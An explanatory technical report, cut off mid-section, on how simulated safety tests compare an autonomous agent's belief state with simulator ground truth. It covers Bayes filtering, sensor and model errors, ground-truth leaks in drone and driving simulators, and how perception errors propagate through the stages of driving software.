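# Gaps between an autonomous agent's world model and ground truth in simulated safety tests

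## What is a mismatch between belief and ground truth?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a driverless car, a drone, a lunar lander or software that operates a computer. None of these has direct access to the state of the world around it. A driverless car carries cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), and its software turns their signals into an estimate of where the road, other vehicles and pedestrians are. The car steers and brakes according to that estimate, so if the estimate is wrong, it may drive into something its software had recorded as empty road.

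Developers test autonomous agents in simulators, programs that compute an artificial world moment by moment. A simulator stores the exact position of every object in its world. This stored state is the ground truth, and testers can compare it with the agent's estimate. Any difference is a mismatch. The customary word for the estimate is "belief", which here means a set of numbers in memory, such as a 10% probability that a pedestrian is ahead. The word doesn't imply thought or awareness.

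### The loop from state to action

A driving agent goes through the same cycle many times a second. The world is in some true state, such as a pedestrian standing beside a parked van on a wet road. The sensors produce an observation, which leaves out most of that state and distorts some of the rest. The agent uses the observation to update its belief state. The planner, the part of the software that picks movements, chooses an action based on the belief state, and the action changes the world. The next observation therefore comes from a state that the agent's earlier beliefs helped to produce. If the belief state omits the pedestrian, the car keeps its speed, and half a second later it has less room to brake.

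Researchers describe this cycle as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought the framework from operations research into artificial intelligence. It has these parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world, and *A*, the actions open to the agent;
- *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
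- *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*), the probability of observation *o* once action *a* has led to state *s′*;
- *R*(*s*, *a*), the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives the observation *o* but never the state *s*. Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator, which maintains the belief state, and a policy, which maps the belief state to an action. In a self-driving car, the planner serves as the policy.

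The belief state *b* gives every possible state a probability *b*(*s*). The agent needs these probabilities because a single best guess, though simpler, leaves out the other states it might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot in an office building that is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If the robot stores only the likelier floor, it will set off at once, but if it stores both, it can first go and read a sign to check which floor it is on.

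### How a belief changes

The standard rule for revising a belief is the Bayes filter. It has two steps. In the first, prediction, the agent works out where its last action has probably left the world:

*p*(*s′*) = Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *b*(*s*)

In the second, correction, it weights each predicted state by how well that state explains the new observation, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

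*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) · *p*(*s′*) / Σₓ *O*(*x*, *a*, *o*) · *p*(*x*)

A small example from the same paper has four squares in a row, with a goal on the third. The other three squares look identical. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent west, and a wall at either end stops it. The agent starts with a one-third probability on each of the three identical squares. It moves east and does not see the goal. Prediction shifts the probability east, and correction sets the goal square to zero because the agent would have seen the goal there. The belief becomes 10%, 45%, 0% and 45%. The agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, which rules out the goal square again and raises the probability of the easternmost square to 74%.

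The filter uses *T* and *O* as well as the old belief and the new observation, so an agent's world model has two parts. One is the belief state, an estimate of the present that changes at every step. The other is the set of assumptions in *T* and *O* about how the world changes and how the sensors behave, which engineers often fix in advance. (Some writers on automated driving use "world model" to mean only the list of perceived objects.) Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the belief state gives the true probabilities because the estimator contains a correct model of the world and of the sensors.

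Many agents run no such filter. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) points out that agents consisting of a large language model in a loop usually keep only a growing text log of what they did and saw. The paper tests the effect of adding a filter on a classic puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent may open a door or listen, and listening points to the correct door 85% of the time. By Bayes' rule, two agreeing readings raise that to 97%, so it helps to listen more than once. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, opened a door on its first turn in every run and succeeded in 32 of 40. Its behavior and success rate were the same when it had to track its belief in prose. When a separate module supplied the computed probabilities, the model listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38 of 40 runs. The gain is suggestive at best, since another batch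 with the same set-up gave 21 successes in 25.

### A pedestrian the sensor misses

Suppose a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is present 10% of the time. Its detector reports 90% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nobody is there. On this approach, the detector reports no pedestrian.

Out of 1,000 such approaches, 100 have a pedestrian, and the detector stays silent on 10 of them. The other 900 have none, and it stays silent on 855. So 10 of the 865 silent approaches have a pedestrian. In the notation of the filter:

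(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 1.2%

The car's belief that a pedestrian is present falls from 10% to 1.2%, but in this run a pedestrian is standing there. The agent reasoned correctly, since its assumptions about the detector and its arithmetic were both right. This was one of the ten runs in a thousand in which a pedestrian is present and the detector misses them. The mismatch came from a sensor error, a difference between what the sensor reports and what is there. Better reasoning from the same missed detection would not have found the pedestrian, but a second sensor or a slower approach that allowed more looks might have.

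If fog cuts the true detection rate to 30% while the agent still assumes 90%, the detector stays silent on 70 of the 100 approaches with a pedestrian. The correct probability of a pedestrian after a silence is then 70 in 925, or 7.6%, but the agent still computes 1.2%. When a pedestrian is in fact present, the agent's figure reflects both a sensor error and a misspecified model. Both probabilities are far from the truth, and the sensor error accounts for most of the gap. But the misspecified model still affects the agent's behavior, because a planner that slows down whenever the probability exceeds 5% would have slowed at 7.6% and does not slow at 1.2%.

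An agent with a misspecified model can also hold a belief that is close to the truth. Suppose the crossing is empty in the same fog, and the detector correctly reports no pedestrian. The agent's 1.2% is then closer to the truth than the 7.6% a correct model would give, even though the agent's model is still wrong. One comparison with ground truth therefore cannot expose a misspecified model. Testers need many approaches in fog where the detector reports nothing, and they would find pedestrians in these more than six times as often as the agent's figure implies.

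The misspecified model does worse with repeated misses. If the pedestrian stays put and the detector misses again, the agent's belief drops to 0.12%, when the correct figure is 5.7%. A third miss takes it to about 0.01%, against a correct 4.3%. These figures treat each look as independent, which is doubtful because whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame will probably hide them in the next. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates, 2026) explains that an ordinary Bayesian filter becomes overconfident because it cannot detect that its model is wrong. The paper separates errors in the sensor model, like the one in the fog, from errors in the motion model, such as a tracker's failure to allow for sharp manoeuvres. With a wrong motion model, the estimate can drift further from the truth over time.

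Mathematicians study the fog problem in a general form. *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification* (2026) runs one filter with the true model and another with a wrong model on the same observations, and bounds the distance between the two filters. This is the comparison between 7.6% and 1.2%. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) traces belief error under a wrong model to the starting belief and the wrong update at every step. Under suitable conditions, the effect of a bad starting belief gradually fades, but each wrong update adds new error.

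The fall from 90% to 30% is a made-up example, and measured effects vary widely. In *FogDrive* (2026), a detector trained only on clear images found 56% of vehicles in light synthetic fog, 44% in moderate fog and 25% in dense fog. One trained on foggy images found 59% in the dense fog. The effect on pedestrian detection was smaller in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), where fog and snow typically reduced the detectors' ability to locate pedestrians by less than 15%. Rain on the lens can matter more. In a small outdoor experiment, *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) recorded a pedestrian detection rate of 8.3% in rain, and 41.6% when a device used air to clear the camera.

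Any fixed detection rate in a world model will therefore be wrong in some weather. Significant errors in the assumed rates of detection and false alarms "inevitably result in erroneous estimates", according to *Multiple Object Tracking in Unknown Backgrounds with Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2017). The tracker in that paper learns both rates as it runs, provided they change slowly relative to how often measurements arrive. This makes sudden changes, such as a car driving into a fog bank, hard to handle.

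### The other gap, between simulator and reality

A simulated test involves two comparisons, one between the agent's beliefs and the simulated world, and another between the simulated world and the real one. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated and a real POMDP. It divides this gap mainly into a dynamics gap, where the two worlds respond differently to the same action, and a perception gap, where the same state produces different observations. The paper notes that some gap always remains because no simulator is perfect.

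The gap between an agent's belief and the simulation is independent of the gap between the simulation and the real world. A car may estimate grip exactly on a simulated road that is stickier than any real one, so it passes the test with no mismatch and then slides on real asphalt. Or the car's assumption about grip may be right for real roads but wrong for the simulated road, in which case the testers record a mismatch caused by the simulator.

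An experiment with household devices shows both gaps. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares matching tasks in a smart-home simulator and on real devices under a camera. The trials with lights showed a gap between simulation and reality. The simulator passed all 240, but the camera caught 42 failures among them, each lasting less than a second. In some, a lamp was still on just after the command to switch it off. The paper also reports that a television's reported state stayed out of date after someone had switched it on by other means, for at least about 160 seconds in the two best-measured cases. An agent that relied on that report would have held a false belief about the real room, with no simulator involved.

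Agreement between simulated and real results can mislead too. A perception system may give matching outputs for a real scene and its synthetic copy while relying on different evidence in each. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) is about diagnosing this problem. This report discusses later how far testers can trust a simulator's physics. From here on, a mismatch means a difference between the agent's world model and the world in which the test runs.

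### Why road tests rarely have the whole truth

Testers can read the true state of a simulation from the simulator's memory. The simulator uses every position and speed to compute the next moment, so testers can log them all. They can also run the same test again.

Nobody has such a record of a real road. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) therefore reserves "ground truth" for a perfect description of the world, and uses "reference" for the approximation that testers get from a better perception system. Every kind of reference is incomplete. Sensors on the test car can barely detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Satellite positioning can locate other road users to within a few centimetres, but only if they carry the equipment, and a pedestrian wearing it as a backpack looks different to the car's sensors. Drones can detect the pedestrian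 behind the van, but not objects under trees or bridges. Testers must also align the reference with the car's own data in time and space, which introduces further error.

Human labels are the most common reference in research, and they are incomplete. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had experts check the labels in well-known image collections. The original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, both collections of street scenes. The KITTI figure includes regions that its makers had deliberately marked as not worth labelling. When the team counted only larger objects that annotators identified with confidence, the missing labels equalled 2.4% of the original number of labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes.

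Labellers overlook more than small, distant objects. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of 46 driving scenes released by the ride-hailing company Lyft. Many involved objects that were close to the car and clearly visible, including a motorcycle. A tester who scored a car against those labels could have marked a correct detection as a false alarm.

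### Different causes, different repairs

Suppose the simulated car hits the pedestrian. If its belief was false, engineers need to fix the sensors, the perception system or the assumptions about them, for example with a better fog detector or an assumed detection rate that changes with visibility. If the car had assigned a 95% probability to a pedestrian being there and kept its speed, the planner made a bad decision, and a better detector would not help. If the pedestrian stepped out five metres ahead of the car while it was doing 50 km/h, it had about a third of a second, so braking could not have prevented the collision even with perfect beliefs. Engineers might then lower the car's speed near parked vans, or conclude that the test is impossible to pass.

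All three runs end in the same collision, and their records may look much alike. *AutonomyLens* (2026), a paper on drone testing, notes that the same telemetry can point to different causes depending on the estimator's state, the controller's mode and the environment. One way to identify impossible tests is to give the same task to a separate planner, as *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) does. If the planner finds a safe course where the agent failed, the agent is at fault, but this result alone doesn't show whether its beliefs or its decisions need to be fixed.

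## How does a simulator keep belief and truth apart?

The simulator and the agent's software often run on the same computer, so nothing physical stops the agent from reading the true state. Whoever builds the test has to decide which data may pass from the simulator to the agent.

### One time step

A simulator advances its world in small steps. Suppose each step covers 10 milliseconds, and a car is approaching a parked van at 50 km/h while a pedestrian walks out from behind the van. One step goes like this:

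1. The physics engine, the part of the simulator that computes motion, takes the car's latest steering and brake commands and works out the new true state. The car moves forward 14 cm and the pedestrian about 1 cm.
2. Sensor models turn the true state into observations. The van still blocks the camera's view of the pedestrian, so the observation contains a van and nobody beside it.
3. The agent's software updates its belief state from the observation.
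4. The planner finds no reason to brake and sends a command to keep the current speed, which the physics engine will use in the next step.
5. A logger records the true state and the belief state, both stamped with the same simulated time.

The log now includes the pedestrian's position in the true state but has no pedestrian in the belief state. Many sensors report less often than the physics engine updates, so on some steps the agent has no new observation and can only predict.

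The simulator and the agent are separate programs that may run at different speeds, so they must be synchronized to share a clock. PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, does this with lockstep, in which the two programs advance together and wait for each other's messages. According to PX4's *Simulation* page, this lets testers run a flight faster or slower than real time, or pause it to step through the code. With lockstep off, both programs follow the computer's own clock and neither waits for the other.

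Lockstep can also hide problems caused by a slow planner. If a planner needs 200 milliseconds to decide, a real car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in the meantime. In lockstep, the simulated world stands still until the planner has finished, so testers have to add the delay themselves to see its effect.

### Three places to draw the boundary

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write *W* for the true world and *W̃* for the perceived world, meaning the list of objects that reaches the planner. In a real car, the sensors *S* and the perception software *P* produce this list, and the driving policy *DP* turns it into a response *R*:

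*W̃* = *P*(*S*(*W*))

*R* = *DP*(*W̃*)

A simulator has to replace *S*, since it has no real light or radio waves to measure. It may replace *P* as well.

If the simulator replaces only *S*, it renders camera images and lidar points, and the car's real perception software processes them. This method exercises the most of the car's own software, but it takes a lot of computing power. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that a simulated camera must match the real one's resolution and frame rate. In *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026) call the method invaluable for debugging rare cases, but too heavy on graphics processors for the huge number of variations that regulators and safety-rating bodies are starting to demand.

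Rendering is limited by the perception gap between simulation and reality, since the software may miss a rendered pedestrian it would have found in a real image, or find one it would have missed. Piazzoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Talwar and colleagues in which perception models transferred poorly between real and synthetic data.

Testers can also skip the images and generate the object list directly. A perception error model takes *W* and returns a list with errors like those of *P*(*S*(*W*)), for instance by dropping a pedestrian or shifting a car half a metre. (A later section explains how engineers build these models.) This takes little computing power, but it leaves out the real perception software, so the test can only contain the kinds of error that the model's builders put in or that their data included. Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the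 car behaves as it would with the real perception system. Properly checking a model built from real-world data would require physical tests. Piazzoni and colleagues also describe an easier but weaker check, which compares the size and distribution of the errors.

Ideal sensing takes even less work to set up. Fei and colleagues describe it as ground truth with two geometric filters, one for the sensor's field of view and one for occlusion, where one object hides another. Everything that passes the filters reaches the agent without noise. The car still can't detect the pedestrian behind the van, so it can hold a false belief even under ideal sensing. But it can't lose a visible pedestrian in fog or misjudge their distance.

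Fei and colleagues compared ideal sensing with an error model in three scenarios. In the first, a driver-assistance system approached a stationary car in darkness. The error model removed the car from the object list for short periods, but the system braked almost exactly as it did with ideal sensing. In the second, the system followed a moving car through fog and rain, and its speed matched the ideal case but its acceleration became jerky.

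The third scenario had two cars ahead, and the nearer one pulled out of the lane. As the two overlapped in the camera's view, the error model sometimes merged them into a single wide object that appeared closer than the real target, and the system braked noticeably for it. A tester using ideal sensing would never have found this reaction, because the two cars would have stayed separate. The error model is based on physical relationships and engineering assumptions, and the team had not yet calibrated it against real sensor data. The result shows that the system can brake for a merged object, but not how often it would on a real road.

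When a car crashes under ideal sensing, every visible object was in its object list and in the right place, so testers can look first at the planner, at objects the sensors could not have seen, and at whether the car could have avoided the crash at all. A later section on ground-truth substitution develops this idea. A pass under ideal sensing gives little evidence of how the car would cope with its real sensors.

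### The Open Simulation Interface

Carmakers, sensor suppliers and simulator companies need a common format to exchange this data between their programs. The Open Simulation Interface (OSI), a free standard from the automotive standards body ASAM, provides one. According to ASAM (2024), it lets users connect any sensor to any automated driving function and any driving simulator. Three of its messages cover the steps from ground truth to what a sensor observes.

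`GroundTruth` describes the simulated world's vehicles and other moving objects, lanes, signs, traffic lights and environmental conditions. It gives positions in one global coordinate system and has no delay. ASAM's *osi3::GroundTruth Struct Reference* (2022) specifies that it cover an area around each simulated vehicle larger than the combined fields of view of that vehicle's sensors.

`SensorView` is the input to a sensor model. It can include the ground truth, along with added information such as where the sensor is mounted on the car. The simulator may trim the ground truth to save computing, but the Open Simulation Interface's *osi3::SensorView Struct Reference* describes this as only an optimisation, not a replacement for a proper model of the sensor's field of view. The sensor model may therefore receive data about the pedestrian behind the van, and must filter it out itself.

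`SensorData` imitates the output of a real sensor, listing detected objects and their positions relative to the sensor. In the example, the pedestrian appears in `GroundTruth` and `SensorView` but not in `SensorData`. The sensor model, the program that reads `SensorView` and writes `SensorData`, therefore separates truth from observation.

Other programs can then read `SensorData` and write a changed version of it. The Open Simulation Interface (OSI) page *Terms and definitions* gives two examples: sensor fusion, which combines several sensors to reduce uncertainty, and fault injection, which may increase it. Fei and colleagues use OSI similarly, with a model that reads the ideal camera's objects and the weather, alters the objects, and passes them to a stand-in for the car's sensor fusion.

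Each detected object has a tracking number from the sensor and can also carry the identity number of the corresponding true object. Testers can use the two numbers to pair a detection with the right pedestrian without guessing from distance. The true-identity field can hold several numbers, so a detection that merges two cars could list both. According to the Open Simulation Interface's *osi3::DetectedItemHeader Struct Reference*, a detection can also include an estimated probability that the object exists and a note of whether the sensor measured the object or only predicted it.

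OSI works better for some of the three boundaries than for others. At ASAM's *Proposal Workshop* in February 2026, experts reported that its messages are often sufficient for testing driving policy and motion planning, but not for some detailed sensor models, which need signals such as raw radar waveforms or the light reaching a camera at each wavelength. OSI also had no standard way for a simulated camera to adjust its exposure to the scene, as a real one does. Companies that need these features have to build their own interfaces.

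### True and estimated state in drone simulators

A drone's most basic beliefs are its estimates of its own position, speed and orientation. The PX4 autopilot usually computes these with an extended Kalman filter, a relative of the Bayes filter that keeps a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. With most external simulators, PX4 sends motor commands to the simulator and receives simulated readings from sensors such as the accelerometer and GPS. The simulator sends the drone's actual position, speed and orientation in a separate message, which testers can log and compare with the estimates.

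The log then has two entries of the same type, `vehicle_local_position` for the estimate and `vehicle_local_position_groundtruth` for the truth, so testers can subtract one from the other field by field. PX4's *VehicleLocalPosition (UORB message)* lists all the fields, including the estimator's standard deviation for its own position error. If the estimate is 3 metres off and the stated standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the estimate is badly overconfident as well as wrong.

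AirSim, a simulator from Microsoft, has one function that returns a drone's state and another that returns its ground-truth motion. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, can use a standard message for the simulator's state. Docs.rs' *Struct SIM_STATE_DATA* lists the message's fields for true attitude, position and velocity. One ArduPilot user needed this message to test deliberate GPS and barometer faults, because the faults also distorted the ordinary position message. In *Enabling SIM_STATE message in ArduCopter SITL logs?*, the user reports that the standard log contained the true latitude and longitude but not the altitude or velocities.

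### When the agent reads the truth by accident

Another ArduPilot user wanted a simulated copter to navigate without GPS. The copter still flew perfect trajectories when the user sent it movement readings that were all zero. According to a reply in the forum thread *GNSS-free navigation in SITL*, the simulated autopilot took its position straight from the simulator by default. Changing one setting made the autopilot use its real estimator, which solved the problem.

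The same setting can make a log misleading. When the autopilot takes its state from the simulator, the estimator may keep running and logging values that don't affect the flight, as a user describes in *Where is the state of the vehicle being logged*. A tester who compared those values with ground truth would be measuring errors in estimates that the drone never used.

Letting an autopilot read the simulator's true state can look like a fix. Georgiev, in *Parameters mismatch between MissionPlanner and aircraft model in Simulink*, reported that the autopilot's display showed a different attitude and altitude from the aircraft model. Switching the autopilot to the simulator's state removed the mismatch. This is fine for testing only the flight controls, but it also removes the difference that a test of beliefs is meant to measure.

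In *PX4 Supported package*, a PX4 user found that a custom controller received only zeros from the ordinary position message and had to read the ground-truth version instead. Arun Mathamkode replied in 2023 that the ordinary message should also work.

Some test set-ups deliberately give the agent ground truth. One from the drone company ModalAI sends the drone's true position in the simulator to the autopilot as if it came from the drone's camera-based motion tracking. The normal estimator still processes readings from the accelerometer and other sensors, but the test cannot reveal errors in the camera tracking.

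The Open Simulation Interface (OSI) can also leak ground truth to the agent. Its *osi3::SensorData Struct Reference* lists a field for a copy of the sensor model's input, "for reference purposes", and that input can contain the ground truth. A planner that reads this field, or the true identity numbers of detected objects, has information no real sensor could give it. Testers can prevent this by logging those fields and deleting them from the message before it reaches the agent.

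Disabling sensors is a simple way to check whether ground truth is leaking to the agent. If a car with every sensor disabled still brakes for pedestrians, it is getting ground truth from the simulator. A partial leak is harder to find. For example, a tracker that receives pedestrians' true identity numbers will never confuse two who cross paths, and testers may mistakenly credit its accuracy to good engineering.

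### Errors from clocks and coordinates

A careless comparison can produce apparent errors even when the agent reads only its sensors. In *Sim EKF2 Estimated Angle vs Ground Truth Angle Discrepancy*, Nick describes a simulated aircraft whose estimated roll and yaw angles always slightly overshot the true ones. The rotation rates matched perfectly, and adjusting the estimator didn't help. Another user suspected that the two sets of angles used different rotation orders. The discrepancy disappeared when Nick's team ran the simulator and the PX4 autopilot in lockstep.

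Delays need care because each reading has two relevant times. Suppose a sensor measures another car's position perfectly but takes 100 milliseconds to deliver the result. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in that time, so the reading is correct for the moment of measurement but 1.4 metres off when it arrives. Testers should compare the sensor's reading with the truth at the time of measurement, and the agent's belief with the truth at the time the planner acted on it. An agent that treats the old position as current is wrong by 1.4 metres, an error it could avoid by allowing for the delay. Open Simulation Interface messages and PX4's position messages have separate fields for the two times.

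Differences in coordinates can cause similar errors. In OSI, ground truth uses global coordinates and `SensorData` uses the sensor's, so testers must convert one to the other before comparing them. They must also agree on which point of a car counts as its position. OSI gives a vehicle's position as the centre of the box around it, but measures the sensor's mounting position from a point at the rear axle. If the two points are 1.3 metres apart and testers ignore the offset, every comparison will be off by 1.3 metres, in a direction that turns with the car. The simulation software Cloe has a function for looking up this offset.

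With drones, testers also have to check the starting point and the sign of each axis. PX4 measures local position from where the drone was when its estimator started, and it treats down as positive. A drone hovering 10 metres above its starting point therefore has a vertical position of −10. Software that treats up as positive would put the drone 10 metres below the starting point, an apparent error of 20 metres.

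Testers can find many of these mistakes with an error-free sensor and an empty road. If a gap appears while the car is parked, the coordinates are probably the cause. If it appears only when the car moves, and grows with speed, the clocks are more likely the cause.

### Objects that no sensor could see

A simulator's ground truth includes objects that are out of the car's sight. With MathWorks' *groundTruthArea*, for instance, testers choose a rectangle around the car, and the software records every simulated object inside it, including a pedestrian hidden behind a van. If testers count every unreported object as a miss, they penalize the car's detector for not reporting a pedestrian it could not see.

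It is better to keep hidden objects in the record and note how visible each one was than to delete them. A hidden pedestrian is still there, and the car's belief state does omit them, so the gap is real. AirSim has a function that tests whether one point is visible from another, which testers can use to record visibility.

Piazzoni and colleagues recommend separate detection statistics for different levels of occlusion, because a single average over hidden and visible objects can give a biased picture of perception. They used the visibility labels in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, which sort objects into four bands: up to 40% visible, 40–60%, 60–80% and above 80%. Missing a pedestrian in the top band suggests a fault in perception. If the pedestrian was completely hidden, it is more useful to check whether the car was going too fast to stop if somebody stepped out.

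## What kinds of mismatch arise, and which are dangerous?

A missing pedestrian is the simplest kind of mismatch, but a driverless car can be wrong about much else. Its belief state is largely a list of objects, each with a position, a speed, a type and an identity number that should stay the same over time. The list is slightly out of date by the time the planner acts on it, because the sensors measured the scene earlier. The car also relies on assumptions, such as how well its tyres grip the road and how other people will move.

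### Errors in the list of objects

A missed detection leaves a real object out of the list, and the planner may then steer through the space the object occupies. A phantom is an entry that matches no real object. A reflection or a stray cluster of lidar points can produce one, and the car may brake hard for nothing, which is dangerous if another car is close behind.

A blind region is an area that the sensors cannot observe, for example because a parked van blocks the view or a lens is dirty. The danger depends on how the software represents the area. If the software marks it as unknown, the planner can slow down in case somebody is there. If the software lists no objects there, the planner cannot distinguish it from empty road.

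If a car's software has the position of a sensor wrong by 10 cm, it will misplace every object by 10 cm. Errors in the sensor's angle have a larger effect on distant objects. A 5° rotation misplaces an object 10 metres away by 0.9 metres, and one 50 metres away by 4.4 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane. The centre of an object can also be right while its edges are wrong. If the software gets the heading of a 12-metre bus wrong by 5°, each end of the bus is half a metre from its estimated position. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) therefore scores detectors by the corners of objects instead of their centres, since planning depends on how much clearance the car has.

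An error in speed becomes an error in position when the planner predicts where a vehicle will be. If the car underestimates an approaching vehicle's speed by 2 metres per second, that vehicle will be 6 metres closer than expected after three seconds. Misidentifying a road user can also make the predicted position wrong. A pedestrian can stop or turn round almost on the spot but a cyclist cannot, so a car that confuses the two may leave room in the wrong place.

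Identity errors are harder to notice because every position in the list can be correct. Suppose two pedestrians walk towards each other and the software swaps their identity numbers as they pass. Each recorded path then joins the first half of one person's walk to the second half of the other's, so both people appear to have turned round. *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (2021) found that such swaps can lead to wrong predictions of where people will go.

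Delay makes even a perfectly measured list of objects wrong by the time the planner uses it. A car crossing ahead at 54 km/h moves 4.4 metres (about one car length) in 0.29 seconds and 8.7 metres (about two) in 0.58 seconds.

### Errors in the agent's assumptions

A car can have a perfect list of objects and still crash because it is wrong about itself or the road. The distance it needs to stop from speed *v* is roughly

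*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*)

where *μ* is the grip between tyres and road and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. From 50 km/h, a car with a grip of 0.8 stops in about 12 metres, and one with a grip of 0.4 needs about 25. A planner that assumes 0.8 might start braking 15 metres from a stationary van. If the true grip is 0.4, the car hits the van at about 31 km/h, although it had located the van correctly all along and could have stopped by braking ten metres earlier. Worn brakes or a heavy load can have the same effect. A car gets little evidence of its grip while it cruises, so the error may stay hidden until it brakes. (An icy road serves as the test case in a later section.)

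Assumptions about how other people will move fail in bursts. The simplest assumption is that everyone keeps their current speed and direction, which works on an open road but fails when someone brakes or turns. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that prediction errors switch between a low-risk and a high-risk mode. On highways, errors stayed mostly in the low-risk mode, with occasional high-risk episodes during lane changes and merges. At urban intersections, they switched modes often and abruptly. Simple statistics, such as the number of road users or their average speed, did not reliably predict a switch.

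Maps go out of date. If roadworks have shifted a lane by two metres since the survey, a car that follows its map will drive two metres out of place, even if it detects every cone and vehicle correctly. An error in the car's estimate of its own position has a similar effect, because it shifts the whole map relative to the car.

The agent also assumes a level of sensor noise. If it assumes too little, it treats random jitter as real movement and becomes too sure of its estimates. If it assumes too much, it responds slowly when an object changes course.

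The hardest mismatch to correct is a possibility that the agent never considers. The Bayes filter updates probabilities by multiplying them, so a state that starts at zero stays at zero regardless of the sensor readings. If a car gives no probability to a vehicle coming the wrong way down a one-way street, it will attribute the readings to something else, such as sensor noise. More data can usually correct the belief if the starting probability is low but not zero.

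### How an error grows from stage to stage

Most driving software works in stages. Detection finds objects in each camera frame or lidar scan. Tracking links those detections over time and estimates the objects' speeds. Prediction extends each track into the future, and the planner chooses a path that avoids the predicted positions.

A small detection error can grow during tracking and again during prediction. Suppose a pedestrian is standing still at the kerb. Detection places them 30 cm too far from the road, then half a second later 30 cm too close to it. A tracker that compared only these two positions would compute a speed of 1.2 metres per second towards the road, about walking pace. Prediction would then put the pedestrian 3.6 metres further on in three seconds, in the middle of the lane. Real trackers smooth over many frames, which reduces random errors, but tracking errors often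 persist from one frame to the next, and smoothing cannot average those away.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled how errors at one stage trigger errors at the next. They distinguish a fault, such as a failing camera chip, from the error it causes, such as a noisy image, and from a failure, such as not braking for a pedestrian. In their model, the rate of errors at the second stage is

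*λ*(*t*) = *λ*₀ + Σᵢ *M* · *ω* · exp(−*ω*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

*λ*₀ is the second stage's own error rate, and each *t*ᵢ is the time of an earlier error at the first stage. *M* is the average number of extra errors that each first-stage error triggers, and *ω* sets how quickly the effect fades. With the paper's example values (*λ*₀ = 3, *M* = 1, *ω* = 2), one bad image raises the rate from 3 errors per unit of time to 5, and one unit of time later it has fallen to about 3.3.

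The team then injected camera faults into a simulated car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Damaged images caused the most missed detections, followed by noisy images and then images distorted by raindrops. This model predicted the number of misses 15% to 54% more accurately than one that ignored the link between the stages.

When a tracker's output feeds a predictor, the main danger is overconfidence. Developers usually train prediction software on clean, hand-labelled paths, so the software in effect assumes that its input is exact. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) ran three such predictors on a real tracker's output from surveillance video of pedestrians. Each predictor draws regions that should contain the person's future position 95% of the time. On footage of a street in Oxford, the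 three predictors' regions did so 83%, 75% and 25.6% of the time.

The team retrained the predictors on paths with realistic, persistent errors and gave them an estimate of how reliable each observation was. Coverage for the worst predictor rose to 86.2%, and its average error, counting only the best of 20 predicted paths, fell from 1.57 to 0.56 metres. But its prediction regions became almost ten times as large, so a planner using them would have to keep further away from people. The recordings came from fixed cameras, so the figures may differ for a moving car.

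Delay can also pass from one stage to another. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) timed obstacle detection in Autoware and in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo's lidar detector took 116 milliseconds per scan on average, while the recordings supplied a new scan every 50 milliseconds, twice the system's default rate. Apollo always takes the newest scan and discards any others that arrived in the meantime, so it dropped 52.7% of scans. Its camera detector needed only 8 milliseconds, but the camera's results were also delayed because the software that combines the sensors waits for the lidar.

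Detection also slowed as the number of detected objects rose, so the planner tends to get older information on crowded streets, where it needs current data. When the team altered the lidar data to provoke more detections, average delay rose by up to 11.5 milliseconds and the share of dropped scans by 9%, and the predicted paths of other road users changed significantly.

### Six kinds of error at one intersection

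Testers can compare the danger of different errors by injecting each kind into the same situation. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), using 18,356 simulated crossings of an intersection without traffic lights. They call any false perception that reaches the controller a "hallucination". Five cars with right of way come from the left at up to 54 km/h, and the automated car has to cross between them. Its controller predicts the gaps in the traffic, picks the nearest one it can reach within the speed limit, and adjusts throttle and brake to arrive on time.

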